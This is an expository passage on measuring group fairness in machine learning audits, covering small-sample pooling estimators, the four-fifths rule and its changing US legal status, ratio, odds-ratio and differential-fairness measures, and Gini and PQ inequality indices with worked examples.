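Many auditors set a minimum group size. *Same Model, Different People* required 100 test records for a selection rate, and also 30 actual positives and 30 actual negatives for error rates. Such minimums prevent the worst results, such as an equalized odds difference of 1.0 that depends on one person. But with only 30 positives, a true positive rate near 0.5 still has a 95% interval that extends about 18 percentage points either side.

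Groups below the minimum size are often the ones an audit most needs to cover. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) used a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients that included 2,689 women and 620 women over 80, but only 6 Hispanic women over 80. Of the 32 groups formed from gender, age and race, nearly half had fewer than 25 people. Merging these small groups into an "other" category keeps them in the audit, but can hide the model's poor performance on one group behind its good performance on the others.

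Pooling lets each group keep its own estimate while borrowing information from the rest. Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024), in *SureMap*, describe two extremes. The naive estimate uses only the group's own data, which makes it unbiased but very noisy for small groups. The pooled estimate gives every group the overall rate, which is stable but assumes away the differences that the auditor is looking for. Most methods compromise:

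estimate = overall rate + B × (group's rate − overall rate), where B = τ² / (τ² + s²).

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true rates across groups, and s is the standard error of the group's observed rate. Suppose the overall rate is 0.10, τ is 0.03, and a group of 20 people has an observed rate of 0.25. Then s² is 0.09/20, B is 0.17, and the estimate is 0.125. If the group had 2,000 people and the same observed rate, B would be 0.95 and the estimate would be 0.24.

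SureMap and the regression method also use the attributes that groups share. The estimate for Hispanic women over 80, for example, can draw on data about other women and other people over 80. Herlihy and colleagues found their method considerably more accurate than separate estimates, especially for small groups. Khodak and colleagues also improved their estimates by combining results from several organizations that use the same model.

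These gains are averages over groups, and an unusual group may get a worse estimate because pooling pulls it towards the others. If a model treats older Hispanic women much worse than their age, gender and ethnicity separately would suggest, and the data include only six of them, pooling will hide most of the problem. Pooling also overcorrects for the noise that spreads the naive estimates out, so the maximum pairwise difference tends to be too large with naive estimates and too small with pooled ones.

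More data would be better than any of these methods, but outside auditors often have only the data a company gives them. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, simulated audits of models that predict recidivism and healthcare coverage. They found that when companies share fewer records or anonymize them to protect privacy, the error in estimates of group differences can increase greatly.

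### When a small gap is certain

Very large samples create the opposite problem, because even a small difference can be statistically significant. Suppose a model selects 50% of one group and 51% of another, with a million people in each. The standard error of the difference is 0.0007, so the 95% interval runs from 0.0086 to 0.0114. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap, but it is still only one percentage point, and the min-max ratio is 0.98.

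Ferrara and colleagues would count this as a violation, because they define a violation as a statistically significant difference from zero. They present this definition as an advantage over an arbitrary threshold, and in their census data the test detected a gap in a large group that a threshold of 0.1 missed. Ignoring a small gap could be a mistake, since a gap of one percentage point among a million people affects 10,000 of them. But true rates are hardly ever exactly equal, so with enough data almost every model would fail the test, including models whose gaps nobody would care about.

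An auditor can avoid this by testing whether the gap exceeds a tolerance instead of whether it differs from zero, as Cherian and Candès did with a tolerance of five percentage points. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) also flags groups using a tolerance set in advance. The million-person example passes with a tolerance of 0.02 and fails with one of 0.005. The data are equally conclusive in both cases, so the verdict depends only on the tolerance the auditor chooses.

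## Ratio measures and the four-fifths rule

A fixed tolerance on the difference between groups' rates is easy to meet when the rates are low. One way to avoid this problem is to set the tolerance on the ratio of the rates, as US employment regulators have done since the 1970s.

### The min-max ratio

The min-max ratio is the lowest group rate divided by the highest. For statistical parity, it uses selection rates:

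statistical parity ratio = min over a of P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) / max over a of P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a).

For equalized odds, it is the smaller of the ratios for true positive rates and false positive rates:

equalized odds ratio = min over y of [min over a of P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) / max over a of P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a)].

In Fairlearn's 18-person example, selection rates of 0.75, 0.50 and 0.50 give a statistical parity ratio of 0.67.

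*Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan, 2021) proposes the min-max ratio as a general way to compare intersectional groups, which combine attributes such as race and gender. The paper also applies the ratio to ranked lists, such as search results for job candidates. It divides each group's share of the top k places by the group's share of all N candidates. The result equals the group's chance of making the top k, multiplied by N/k. Because N/k is the same for every group, it cancels out of the ratio, whereas a difference would depend on the length of the list.

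Their main example is a model that predicts whether law students will pass the bar exam. A false negative is a student who passed although the model predicted failure.

| Groups defined by | Lowest false negative rate | Highest false negative rate | Difference | Min-max ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | Women, 0.0063 | Men, 0.0174 | 0.011 | 0.36 |
| Race | White, 0.0102 | Nonwhite, 0.0258 | 0.016 | 0.40 |
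| Both | Asian women, 0.0024 | Black men, 0.0653 | 0.063 | 0.037 |

The difference in the bottom row is well within the 0.1 convention, but the model was 27 times as likely to make this mistake about Black men as about Asian women. The rate for Asian women, the lowest of any group, matches a single error among 417 people, so the exact ratio is unreliable. The rate for white women was 0.0038, and dividing it by the rate for Black men still gives a ratio of 0.058.

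Combining the attributes made the disparity look worse on both measures, so the choice of groups was partly what revealed it. For instance, women had a lower false negative rate than men overall, but the rate for Black women (0.039) was more than twice that for white men (0.015).

Ghosh and colleagues present the min-max ratio as in the spirit of the philosopher John Rawls, who judged inequalities by how they affect the worst-off. The resemblance is limited because levelling down can improve the ratio, and Rawls would not have counted that as progress.

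### The four-fifths rule

The best-known threshold for a ratio comes from employment law. In 1971, a panel of 32 professionals assembled by a California commission drew up an 80% test for hiring procedures. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted it in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate for any group below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". If an employer hires 50% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants, the ratio is 0.40, which is below the 0.80 threshold.

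Adverse impact is one part of a disparate-impact claim, which challenges a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, such a claim has up to three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer can defend the practice by proving that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
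3. The plaintiff can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer's needs with less disparity.

As Fairlearn's documentation explains, a violation of the four-fifths rule can support an initial case, but the plaintiff must still show that the practice caused the disparity. Žliobaitė (2015) therefore overstates the rule in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* by writing that US courts deem decisions discriminatory if the ratio is below 80%.

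A disparity can also have an explanation that the ratio doesn't show. In 1973, men who applied to graduate school at Berkeley were more likely than women to get in. But women tended to apply to more competitive departments, and only four of the 85 departments showed bias against women, while six showed bias against men. Žliobaitė recommends comparing people from different groups who have similar qualifications, though someone then has to decide which qualifications are legitimate.

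An employer can pass the four-fifths test and still be found to have caused adverse impact, because the guidelines allow smaller disparities to count if they are both statistically and practically significant. Some courts have checked practical significance by recalculating the result after moving a few people from "fail" to "pass". Since the 1980s, courts have also questioned the 80% figure as arbitrary.

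An employer can also break the law by trying to fix a bad ratio. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), Black and Hispanic candidates had disproportionately failed a fire department's tests, and the department refused to promote white firefighters because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court ruled that this refusal was illegal discrimination.

The four-fifths rule is stricter than the 0.1 convention when the highest rate is below 50% and more lenient when it is above 50%. A ratio of 0.8 means that the difference is a fifth of the highest rate, so the two thresholds coincide when that rate is 50%. If the highest rate is 90%, for example, the four-fifths rule permits a lowest rate of 72%, a difference of 18 points.

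Applying the rule separately to each stage of a hiring process can also miss a large overall disparity. Suppose there are four rounds, and 80% of the remaining men and 68% of the remaining women pass each one. The ratio in each round is 0.85, which satisfies the rule. But 41% of the men and only 21% of the women get the job, so the overall ratio is 0.85⁴, or 0.52.

Machine learning researchers often borrow the 0.8 threshold as a general test of fairness. Fairlearn's documentation objects that the rule "has no validity" outside US federal employment law. It warns that passing may give developers an unjustified sense of legal safety, and that no threshold can replace examining who might be harmed and how. This is a good argument against treating 0.8 as a legal or scientific standard in lending or medicine, and it also applies to the 0.1 convention. It does not rule out using ratios, which Fairlearn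 also provides.

### The legal position in 2026

The federal government now largely opposes the rule. In Executive Order 14281, signed on April 23, 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact claims. In December 2025, the Justice Department issued a rule removing disparate-impact liability from its regulations.

On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department announced a legal opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to discriminate by race. The guidelines it challenges include the Uniform Guidelines, according to the law firm Felhaber. According to the opinion, an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, useful or serves a valid business purpose. In a response summarized by the law firm Husch Blackwell, former agency leaders countered that the Supreme Court has long treated the bans on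 disparate treatment and disparate impact as compatible. They also criticized the opinion for relying heavily on a concurrence in *Ricci* that only Justice Scalia signed.

The opinion and the executive order object to presuming discrimination whenever outcomes differ. The four-fifths rule is milder, since it tolerates some disparity and allows the employer a defence. But *Ricci* shows that the worry about pressure on employers has some basis.

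The EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists projected dates of November 2026 for final action and January 2027 for the rescission to take effect, but cautions that such dates often slip. According to the law firm NT Lakis, the federal personnel office has already removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations, effective July 31.

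Title VII remains in force, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims. It is unclear whether courts will continue to find the guidelines persuasive after their withdrawal. Burrows (2026) argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that Title VII covers AI hiring tools as it does any other screening device. Burrows chaired the EEOC when it began applying the law to such tools.

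New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish the results of a recent independent bias audit. The audit reports an "impact ratio" for each group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. The lowest impact ratio is therefore the min-max ratio. The law sets no minimum, so employers must publish a low ratio, but it isn't in itself a violation.

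If a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the city's audit uses the share of each group scoring above the median. This can make a tool look fairer than it is in use. Suppose two equally large groups have normally distributed scores with the same spread, and their averages are a fifth of a standard deviation apart. About 54% of one group and 46% of the other score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 2% of applicants, the rates are about 2.5% and 1.5%, and the ratio is 0.61.

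### Approvals or rejections?

The main fault of the min-max ratio is that, unlike the difference, it depends on which outcome the auditor counts. Approval rates of 98% and 99% have a ratio of 0.99, while the corresponding rejection rates of 2% and 1% have a ratio of 0.5.

In the law school example, Ghosh and colleagues used false negative rates and got a ratio of 0.037. Elsewhere in the paper, they define an equal opportunity ratio that uses true positive rates, which are one minus the false negative rates. The true positive rates are 0.935 for Black men and 0.998 for Asian women, which gives a ratio of 0.94. So two equally standard ways of measuring the same condition make this model look either very unfair or almost perfectly fair. Fairlearn's equalized odds ratio uses true positive rates, while Yeh and colleagues use false negative rates, so their ratios for the same model may differ widely.

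The four-fifths rule compares groups' selection rates, which makes it lenient when most applicants succeed. An employer who accepts every man and 80% of women has a ratio of exactly 0.8 and passes, although every rejected applicant is a woman.

An auditor could count the outcome that matters most to the people affected. Being hired is a rare benefit, so it makes sense to count hires. When nearly everyone gets a benefit, such as permission to open a bank account, the auditor should probably count refusals. But many cases are less clear, and a company that can choose freely will be tempted to count whichever outcome gives a ratio closer to 1.

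### Odds ratios and differential fairness

Two measures avoid the choice. The first is the odds ratio. The odds of approval are the approval rate divided by the rejection rate, so an approval rate of 98% means odds of 0.98/0.02, or 49 to 1. For a lowest rate u and a highest rate v,

odds ratio = [u / (1 − u)] / [v / (1 − v)].

Approval rates of 98% and 99% correspond to odds of 49 and 99, so the odds ratio is 49/99, or 0.49. Counting rejections instead of approvals inverts both odds, and dividing the smaller by the larger gives 0.49 again. Žliobaitė attributes the popularity of odds ratios in other sciences to their convenient relation to logistic regression. If group membership is one of the inputs to a logistic regression, its coefficient is the logarithm of the odds ratio between the groups, with the other inputs held fixed.

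The second is differential fairness, which Foulds and colleagues introduced in 2020 for intersectional groups. It considers every outcome and every pair of groups and keeps the largest log ratio:

ε = max over y, a, a′ of ln [P(Ŷ = y | A = a) / P(Ŷ = y | A = a′)].

An ε of 0 means that every outcome is equally likely for all groups. For approval rates of 98% and 99%, the largest ratio is between the rejection rates, 2% and 1%, so ε is ln 2, or about 0.69. No outcome's probability differs between two groups by more than a factor of e^ε, so if each outcome has a non-negative value to the people who receive it, the average value can't differ by more than that factor either.

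Ghosh and colleagues have an equivalent measure for models with several labels. They compute the min-max ratio for each label and keep the smallest, which equals e^(−ε). The formula ignores the true labels, so it measures statistical parity, although they call it a version of equalized odds. For the invented lender that approves, refers or denies applications, the ratios are 0.80, 0.33 and 0.44, so ε is ln 3, or 1.10. This lender would pass the four-fifths rule if an auditor applied it only to approvals.

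The table compares these measures for two groups.

| Approval rates | Difference | Ratio of approvals | Ratio of rejections | Odds ratio | ε |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% and 2% | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| 50% and 51% | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| 98% and 99% | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| 8% and 10% | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 40% and 50% | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
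| 72% and 90% | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 1.03 |
| 80% and 100% | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 | infinite |

With two outcomes, the odds ratio is the product of the two ratios to its left, while differential fairness uses only the smaller one. The odds ratio therefore lies between e^(−2ε) and e^(−ε), and choosing between the odds ratio and differential fairness matters less than choosing either one over a plain ratio.

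The odds ratio is easier to misread. At approval rates of 72% and 90%, the odds ratio is 0.29, which could be taken to mean that one group is less than a third as likely to be approved as the other, when it is 80% as likely. Differential fairness has a clearer meaning and works with any number of labels, but one rare label can determine the score. If a model refers one in 1,000 applicants in one group and three in 1,000 in another, ε is at least 1.10 even if both groups have the same approval rate.

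Both measures also treat approval rates of 98% and 99% as just as unequal as rates of 1% and 2%. Anyone who thinks the first case is harmless will see this as a defect. Making a measure give the same result whether it counts approvals or denials means accepting that a large ratio in either is a problem.

### Rates of zero

A min-max ratio of zero gives little information about the size of the gap between groups. If no one in one group is selected, the ratio is zero whether the other group's rate is 0.1% or 90%. If no one in any group is selected, the ratio is 0/0, and the auditor needs a convention, such as Yeh and colleagues' decision to count this as equality. Odds ratios and differential fairness have the same problems at rates of 100%.

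In Fairlearn's 18-person example, the one correct rejection in group b raises the equalized odds difference to 1.0 and makes the equalized odds ratio zero.

Foulds and colleagues deal with zeros by smoothing, which means adding a small constant α to each count before computing the rates. For a yes-or-no classifier,

smoothed rate = (number selected + α) / (group size + 2α).

Suppose α is 1, and a very large group has a selection rate of 10%. The model selects none of the 20 members of a second group. That group's smoothed rate is 1/22, or 0.045, so the min-max ratio is 0.45 instead of 0. With 2,000 members and no selections, the ratio would be 0.005. The lower ratio seems right, since 2,000 rejections are much stronger evidence than 20. But a group with a single rejected member would have a smoothed rate of 1/3, which makes it look like the favoured group. Results for small groups also depend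 on α. Halving it to 0.5 would lower the ratio for the group of 20 from 0.45 to 0.24.

### Two opposite recommendations

Žliobaitė advises against ratios because they change very fast at low selection rates and can indicate high discrimination where there is almost none, but Yeh and colleagues recommend them because of this sensitivity to low rates.

Žliobaitė's advice rests on simulations with a known amount of discrimination, d. Each simulated data set has 10,000 people with random scores. The simulation picks a share d of them and reassigns their group membership so that those in the favoured group have the highest scores within that share. It then selects the top scorers from the whole data set. Žliobaitė varied d, the size of the groups and the share of people selected, and averaged each result over 100 runs.

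The measure that recovered d best was the normalized difference, which Žliobaitė had proposed earlier. It divides the difference between two groups' selection rates by the largest difference possible, given how many people the model selects:

normalized difference = (favoured group's rate − other group's rate) / d_max,

where d_max is the smaller of two fractions: the share of people selected divided by the favoured group's share of the population, and the share rejected divided by the other group's share. For the bank that preselects mortgage applicants, d_max is 0.41/0.75, or 0.547. The difference of 0.093 between experienced and young applicants is therefore 17% of the maximum.

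Two of the settings show the reason for the advice. In both, the disadvantaged group makes up 90% of the population. The figures are the averages the procedure should produce.

| | 90% selected, d = 1 | 10% selected, d = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Favoured group's rate | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Disadvantaged group's rate | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| Difference | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Min-max ratio | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| Normalized difference | 1.00 | 0.10 |

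In the first setting, discrimination is as bad as it can be, because the model rejects nobody from the favoured group. Yet the difference is small, and the ratio passes the four-fifths rule. In the second, discrimination affects only a tenth of the population, but the ratio is far below 0.8.

The simulations are weaker evidence for the normalized difference than they seem. The gap is as large as possible among the people whose group membership the simulation rearranges, and zero on average among everyone else. The overall difference is therefore d × d_max, and dividing by d_max must give d. The normalized difference performs best because the simulation is built on the same definition of discrimination.

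Whether the ratio of 0.47 exaggerates the disparity depends on whether one counts misallocated places or compares each person's chance of selection. Among 1,000 people in the second setting, the model selects 19 of the 100 favoured people and 81 of the other 900. Equal rates would require moving only nine places from the favoured group to the other, a tenth of the 90 places that the worst possible discrimination would misallocate. But each disadvantaged person has less than half a favoured person's chance of being selected.

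The normalized difference is also closer to a ratio than Žliobaitė's advice suggests. If two groups are equally large and the model selects at most half of all people, d_max is the sum of the two selection rates. Writing r for the min-max ratio,

normalized difference = (highest − lowest) / (highest + lowest) = (1 − r) / (1 + r).

In this case the normalized difference depends only on the ratio of the selection rates. Rates of 1% and 2% give 0.33, while rates of 50% and 51% give about 0.01. Rates of 98% and 99% also give 0.33, because above one half the formula uses rejection rates instead. The normalized difference therefore has the sensitivity to low rates that Yeh and colleagues want, and it is the same whether one counts approvals or rejections.

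But the normalized difference depends on group sizes. With the same rates of 1% and 2%, it is 0.47 if the disadvantaged group is 10% of the population and 0.09 if that group is 90%. This makes it awkward for comparing a model's performance in two places with different group proportions.

Žliobaitė also objects that ratios are asymmetric. Dividing the disadvantaged group's rate by the favoured group's gives a number between 0 and 1, but if the disadvantage is reversed, the result can be anything above 1. Taking logarithms or always putting the lower rate on top solves this. The objection does not extend to using the maximum, since Žliobaitė, based on conversations with legal experts, recommends reporting the largest of all the comparisons when there are more than two groups.

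### A value judgement

*Implicit Value Judgments in the Measurement of Health Inequalities* (Harper et al., 2010) argues that choosing between differences and ratios involves a value judgement. Between 1950 and 1988, for example, the gap between Black and White infant mortality in the United States shrank as a difference but grew as a ratio. Someone who cares most about how many extra Black infants die per 1,000 births will call this progress, but someone who cares most about how many times likelier a Black infant is to die may not, and no calculation can settle which of them is right.

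Facts about the setting can still make one judgement more reasonable than the other. Suppose an employer with 100 jobs hires 12% of the 500 applicants in one group and 8% of the 500 in another. The next year, twice as many people from each group apply, and the employer hires the same number from each. The rates fall to 6% and 4%, so the difference halves, but the employer has not become fairer. The ratio stays at 0.67, which is a good reason for employment regulators to prefer it.

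Suppose a better fraud detector halves every group's false positive rate. The difference halves and the ratio is again unchanged, but this time the smaller difference reflects a real improvement, because fewer people in the worse-off group are wrongly accused.

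## The Gini index and the PQ index as replacements

The min-max ratio handles low rates, but it still leaves out every group between the highest and the lowest. Sheng and colleagues want a measure that compares rates by division and uses all of them. They compute one rate per group, as in the usual calculation, but then treat the rates like incomes and measure how unequally the groups share the total, instead of taking the largest difference.

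The Gini index and the PQ index are sparsity measures, a term from signal processing. A list of numbers is sparse if a few entries hold most of the total, so a list of equal rates is the least sparse possible.

### Two inequality indices

Economists have used the Gini index to study incomes since the 1910s. For d groups with rates w₁, …, w_d and a mean rate of m,

Gini index = (sum of |wᵢ − wⱼ| over all i and j) / (2 × d² × m).

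This is the average pairwise difference that Sinigaglia and colleagues list, divided by twice the mean rate.

The PQ index comes from Diao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks from a Sparsity Perspective*, who used it to decide how much of a neural network they could delete. It compares two norms, which are ways of measuring the size of a list of numbers:

‖w‖ₚ = (sum of wᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

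PQ index = 1 − d^(1/q − 1/p) × ‖w‖ₚ / ‖w‖_q, with p smaller than q.

Sheng and colleagues use p = 1 and q = 2 for their main results, which makes the formula much simpler:

PQ index = 1 − mean / root mean square.

The root mean square is the square root of the average squared rate. It equals the mean if all the rates are the same and exceeds it otherwise. Its square equals the squared mean plus the variance, so this version of the PQ index depends only on the ratio of the rates' standard deviation to their mean.

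For rates of 0.01 and 0.02, the mean is 0.015 and the average pairwise difference is 0.005, counting each group's zero difference from itself. The Gini index is therefore 0.005 / 0.03, or 0.167. The root mean square is 0.0158, so the PQ index is 0.051. The table also includes rates of 0.50 and 0.51 and the four five-group models from the discussion of what the maximum discards.

| Rates | Maximum pairwise difference | Gini index | PQ index |
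| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01, 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.167 | 0.051 |
| 0.50, 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.00005 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.25 |

Both indices distinguish all the cases that the maximum pairwise difference scores equally. They also separate the bottom two models, which have the same average pairwise difference, because both indices divide by the mean rate, which is 0.42 in one model and 0.18 in the other.

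But the same division can produce the opposite ranking. For a yes-or-no model, Sheng and colleagues compute the index once for approvals and once for rejections, then keep the larger result. Suppose a model approves 90% of four groups and 50% of a fifth. The rejection rates are 0.1 for four groups and 0.5 for one, so the Gini index is 0.36. If the model instead approves 90% of one group and 50% of the other four, the index is 0.15, a better score even though four groups are left behind instead of one. The index is high when a few groups receive most of a rare outcome, which may or may not mean that many groups are badly off.

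### With two groups, a rescaled ratio

Take two groups with rates a and b, where a is lower. Their average pairwise difference is (b − a)/2 and twice their mean is a + b. Dividing one by the other, and writing r for the min-max ratio a/b, gives

Gini index = (1 − r) / (2 × (1 + r)).

A similar calculation gives

PQ index = 1 − (1 + r) / √(2 × (1 + r²)).

With two groups, the Gini index and the PQ index depend only on the min-max ratio r and fall as r rises, so they rank results exactly as r does. A ratio of 0.8, the four-fifths threshold, corresponds to a Gini index of 0.056 and a PQ index of 0.006. A ratio of zero corresponds to a Gini index of 0.5 and a PQ index of 0.29.

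Taking the larger result over both labels fixes one fault of the plain ratio. Approval rates of 98% and 99% get a Gini index of 0.167, the same as approval rates of 1% and 2%, because the corresponding rejection rates are 2% and 1%. Differential fairness also uses whichever outcome has the more extreme ratio, so with two groups it ranks models in the same order as the indices. The indices can therefore have an advantage over ratio measures only when there are three or more groups.

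### The six properties

Sheng and colleagues' main theoretical argument is that their indices have six properties and the maximum pairwise difference has only two of them. Hurley and Rickard (2008) compiled the list for signal processing in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*. They tested 15 measures, and only the Gini index had all six properties. Diao and colleagues later proved that the PQ index does too. Four of the properties come from the economist Hugh Dalton's 1920 work on income inequality.

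The table starts from four groups and changes their rates to illustrate each property.

| Property | Requirement | Rates | Maximum pairwise difference | Gini index | PQ index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (Starting point) | | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.292 | 0.115 |
| Robin Hood | Moving some of a higher rate to a lower one reduces the score | 0.1, 0.25, 0.35, 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.271 | 0.101 |
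| Scaling | Multiplying all rates by the same number changes nothing | 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.292 | 0.115 |
| Rising Tide | Adding the same amount to all rates reduces the score | 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| Cloning | Adding a copy of every group changes nothing | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.292 | 0.115 |
| Bill Gates | Once a group is far enough ahead, raising it further increases the score | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.406 | 0.208 |
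| Babies | Adding a group with a rate of zero increases the score | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.433 | 0.209 |

The maximum pairwise difference has the Cloning and Bill Gates properties. It also rises in the bottom row, but it lacks the Babies property because it wouldn't rise if some group already had a rate of zero.

The six-to-two score exaggerates the contrast because the properties overlap. Hurley and Rickard prove that any measure with Robin Hood and Scaling also has Bill Gates, and that adding Cloning guarantees Babies. Rising Tide also follows from Robin Hood and Scaling. If we add a constant to every rate and then scale all the rates down to restore the original total, every rate ends up closer to the mean. A series of Robin Hood transfers could produce the same result.

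The three remaining independent requirements are Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning. The maximum pairwise difference satisfies only Cloning, while the min-max ratio satisfies both Scaling and Cloning. The case for an index over a ratio therefore depends on Robin Hood, that is, on whether a change among the middle groups should affect the score.

Some of these requirements suit incomes better than group rates. Incomes have no upper limit, but a rate can't exceed 1, so a group may not be able to get "far enough ahead" for the Bill Gates requirement to apply. Rising Tide is a more serious problem because extra false positives, unlike extra income, are bad for the people who get them. If false positive rates rise from 1% and 2% to 11% and 12%, the Gini index falls from 0.167 to 0.022, even though the model now wrongly flags ten more of every 100 innocent people in each group. The maximum pairwise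 difference stays at 0.01, so it at least doesn't indicate an improvement.

Scaling is also open to dispute. Dalton proposed that multiplying everyone's income by a constant should reduce inequality, and later economists replaced this with the rule that it should leave inequality unchanged. Anyone who cares mainly about how many people a disparity affects has reason to reject Scaling for fairness measures.

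### The highest possible score

Both indices are zero when all the rates are equal and highest when one group has a positive rate and every other group has a rate of zero. With d groups, the highest value is 1 − 1/d for the Gini index and 1 − 1/√d for the PQ index.

| Groups | Highest Gini index | Highest PQ index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.86 |

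A Gini index of 0.3 is more than half the worst possible score with two groups, but less than a third of the worst possible score with 50 groups. This makes it hard to compare, say, a model's fairness by gender with its fairness by age, or to set one threshold for both.

Dividing by the highest possible value would put every score between 0 and 1, but it would violate Cloning. Rates of 0 and 0.5 would score 1, but duplicating each rate would lower the score to 0.67. Hurley and Rickard call Cloning "somewhat controversial" and say it matters less when the number of entries is fixed. The Hoyer measure, which is the PQ index divided by its highest value, fails only Cloning.

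### Inequalities linking the three measures

Sheng and colleagues also state three inequalities. Write M for the maximum pairwise difference and m for the mean rate. In slightly rearranged form, they are:

Gini index ≤ M / (2m)

M ≤ 2 × √(2 × PQ index) × ‖w‖₂

PQ index ≤ Gini index.

The top inequality holds because no pair of groups differs by more than M, but the bound it gives is twice as large as necessary. The average pairwise difference is at most M/2, which occurs when half the groups are at each extreme, so the Gini index can't exceed M/(4m). With two groups, it always equals M/(4m).

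The middle inequality means that a small PQ index limits the maximum pairwise difference. But ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared rates, so it grows with the number of groups, and the bound gets weaker as groups are added. Suppose one group has a rate of 0.1 and 49 groups have a rate of 0.5. The PQ index is only 0.0064, but the inequality only guarantees that M is at most 0.79.

The bottom inequality is true for two groups but false in general. For example, if one group has a rate of 0.60 and 19 groups have a rate of 0.03, the PQ index is 0.57 and the Gini index is 0.46. The mistake is in the proof that the PQ index is convex for rates with a fixed total, which wrongly assumes that every increasing function of a convex function is convex. So although both indices have all six properties, they can differ considerably when one group is far ahead of many others.

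### An earlier use in face recognition

Researchers in face recognition had already replaced the maximum pairwise difference with a Gini index. Howard and colleagues proposed the Gini Aggregation Rate for Biometric Equitability, or GARBE, in 2022. It is a weighted average of two Gini indices, one for false match rates and one for false non-match rates, each multiplied by d/(d − 1) to correct for small numbers of groups.

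GARBE uses the Gini index to keep differences in false non-matches from far outweighing those in false matches, as they do in the Fairness Discrepancy Rate. Among the 126 algorithms, the median Gini index was 0.74 for false matches and 0.33 for false non-matches, so the two are on similar scales. False matches contributed more to GARBE than false non-matches did once the weight on false matches reached 0.4, compared with about 0.99 for the Fairness Discrepancy Rate. The Gini index also works when one group has no errors, unlike the ratio of the highest error rate to the lowest.

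*A Comparison of Differential Performance Metrics* (2024) applies GARBE to speaker recognition systems. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) uses the Gini index for group error rates and cites the international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10 for this choice. Öztürk and colleagues report the Gini index alongside the maximum pairwise difference and two ratios. Sheng and colleagues mainly add a general framework that covers statistical parity, several labels and regression.

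Some evidence suggests that GARBE works well with several groups. *Sum of Group Error Differences* (2024) compares bias measures on simulated systems with more than one disadvantaged group. Only GARBE and one other measure passed every test. Measures based on the standard deviation wrongly fell when one test increased the disadvantage of the third of four groups, changing the ratio of error rates from 1:1:2:5 to 1:1:3:5.

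However, the Gini index can have the same flaw. For error rates of exactly 1%, 1%, 2% and 5%, it is 0.361, but it falls to 0.350 if the third rate rises to 3%. The change widens some gaps and narrows others, but it also raises the mean, and dividing by a larger mean lowers the score. GARBE presumably passed because it combines two kinds of error, measured at a single threshold for all groups, and the proportions between those error rates can differ from the proportions set in the simulation.

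### Experiments on standard data sets

Sheng and colleagues tested whether their measures lead to the same conclusions as the usual ones. For classification they used five real data sets and a simulated one:

| Data set | Task | People | Labels | Groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UCI Adult | Income above $50,000 | 48,842 | 2 | 2 |
| COMPAS | Reoffending | 7,918 | 2 | 2 |
| HSLS | Top half of test scores | 14,509 | 2 | 2 |
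| Enem | Exam grade in Brazil | 50,000 | 5 | 5 |
| ACSIncome | Income bracket | 1,664,500 | 5 | 5 |
| Simulation | Invented label | 5,000 | 2 | 2 |

They trained logistic regressions and applied eight methods for reducing bias, including FairProjection, Agarwal and colleagues' reduction, and Xian and Zhao's LinearPost. For regression, they tested three methods on crime rates in US communities, law students' grades and simulated data. They repeated the main experiments with ten random splits into training and test data. FairProjection, which Alghamdi, Hsu and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Beyond Adult and COMPAS*, already limits relative gaps because it requires each group's rate to be within a given percentage of the overall rate.

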